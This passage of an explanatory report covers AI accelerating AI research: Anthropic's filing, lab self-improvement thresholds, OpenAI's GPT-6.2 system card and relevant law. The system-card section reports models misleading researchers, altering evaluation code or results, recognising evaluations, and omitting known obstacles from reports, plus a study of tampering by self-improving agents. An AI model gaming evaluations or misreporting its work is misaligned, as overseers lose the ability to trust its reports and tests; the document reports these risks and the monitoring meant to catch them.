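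Amodei's call for a slower pace is also commercially difficult for Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the original filing as making "closing the loop" the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it doesn't do so. He takes the company's position to be that it will admit outside evaluators voluntarily but slow down only if the rest of the industry does. That condition is consistent with the call, since a company that stops alone may only change which company leads, but it means the call hasn't yet committed Anthropic to slowing down.

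Ball opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. Laboratories rely on AI to monitor other agents, strengthen security and study how models work, and he thinks safety research might become impossible without it. The alignment repairs by Chen and colleagues partly support his view, but they worked only on failures that had a benchmark, so the same tools may speed up capability research more than safety research.

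Salvaggio doubts the premise, arguing that the recent gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers, which explains why models have improved so much at coding but doesn't show that they are gaining the other abilities that research requires. He cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote them to judge the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they were poor at choosing hypotheses, responded badly to feedback, and didn't start again when an approach had clearly failed.

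Two case studies can't establish what agents can do in general, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be better. But the agents failed at the part of research that the benchmarks leave out, so the study is useful evidence to weigh against an index built on checkable tasks. Salvaggio's other argument is weaker. He compares a self-improving system to a microphone that picks up its own speaker until the sound distorts. That could happen to a system that learned only from its own output, but at Anthropic people choose the direction, and experiments and users supply new information in every cycle.

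John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, takes a middle view. He says researchers have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next, and that earlier attempts to have models improve new ones brought minor gains rather than creative leaps. On the evidence so far, minor gains may be enough to matter. METR's doubling, if it is right, came from assistants that speed up ordinary work and did not require a model with the judgment of a great scientist.

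### The companies' thresholds

Frontier laboratories publish safety frameworks that tie stronger precautions to named levels of capability. The table gives the self-improvement levels from the 2025 versions, which state them in comparable form. Anthropic has since reworded its framework.

| Threshold | What crosses it | What it triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | A year of progress worth two years at the average pace of 2018 to 2024 | Security against theft of the model by state-level attackers |
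| OpenAI, High | An effect like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | The third of its recommended security levels |
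| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The fourth of its recommended security levels |

The same facts would lead to different outcomes under these rules. A laboratory that had doubled its pace because of AI would be at or near Anthropic's threshold and would probably meet Google DeepMind's first level, though "substantially" has no number attached. It would be far short of the fivefold speed that triggers a halt at OpenAI. Most of the precautions guard against a rival or a hostile state stealing the model, and would not slow the company that owns it.

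Anthropic currently defines its threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In the amended filing, published three days before METR's assessment, the company said it might "imminently" meet this definition, based on its estimates and its expectations for future models. It had not found that any current model met the definition. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already met it.

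The phrase "attributable to AI" is ambiguous enough to support both views. On the earlier arithmetic, a doubling of which 80% is due to AI means that AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Anthropic is therefore close to the threshold but below it if the policy requires AI alone to double the pace, and has probably reached it if the policy requires only a doubling that is mostly due to AI. Because METR's range for the total speedup is 1.3 to 3, the answer is uncertain under either reading.

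A company may also recognise too late that it has crossed a threshold based on pace. According to the filing, the data arrive late, and Anthropic hasn't always recognised an acceleration promptly and may fail to do so again. Once a company can show that its research has gone twice as fast for a year, it has already made the two years of progress that the threshold was supposed to warn about. Anthropic is considering a policy change to keep people in charge of frontier development, and McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its threshold, along with new safety and security measures.

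OpenAI tests individual models, which can give an earlier warning. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes a section on the evaluations for High self-improvement capability. In the card, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI calls Astra the first model at the High level that it has deployed externally.

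The tests come in two stages. In the first, the model has to find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, and write a kernel that runs faster on an OpenAI chip while giving the same output. In the second, it has to train a small language model to a set accuracy in less time, improve an existing model within a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems with held-out data. These tasks resemble the jobs AlphaEvolve and autoresearch do, and a program can score all of them. They provide little evidence of whether the model could choose a research direction.

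The card also describes how a research model could do harm by altering evaluation code or results, producing unsuitable training data, or misleading researchers about an experiment. Such actions might look like ordinary work, pass review, and weaken the safety measures of later models. Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of tampering in small self-improving agents, and a company that uses such agents to build its products now lists it as a risk. Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated, and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Both traits make threshold test results harder to trust.

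OpenAI responded with wider monitoring for misaligned behaviour and stronger containment during internal training and testing. These measures are more relevant than limits on customers, because the risk from self-improvement arises inside the laboratory, before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that models must now pass one safety review before they move from research to internal use and another before release, and that frontier training takes place without live internet access. OpenAI sets these rules and enforces them through internal bodies.

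Outside groups have begun to propose alternatives. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the danger depends on how a company uses a model as well as on what the model can do. The same Claude model could suggest code to an engineer or run a closed loop that retrains its successor, and only the closed loop would be strong recursion. The institute can only recommend safeguards because it has no power over the laboratories.

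### What the law adds

California and the European Union regulate companies' processes, but no law in either makes a company stop, slow down or seek permission when AI accelerates its research by a given amount. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar.

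SB 53 therefore gives a company's own threshold some legal force. If a developer commits to taking precautions at a given threshold and then fails to take them, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer writes these commitments itself and can legally change them, even when it is about to cross the threshold, provided that it publishes the new version with its reasons.

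The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses the subject more directly, listing the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they assess systemic risk. It also has them define levels of risk and say what they will do at each. The company again proposes the level at which automated research becomes unacceptable, though the EU's AI Office can question the proposal.

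Regulators would also need better information than the public has now. The evidence that METR found most informative about Anthropic is in a report that only METR and Anthropic have read in full. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the report. Legislators could then see the figures without publishing the recipe for faster progress that McCandlish worries about.
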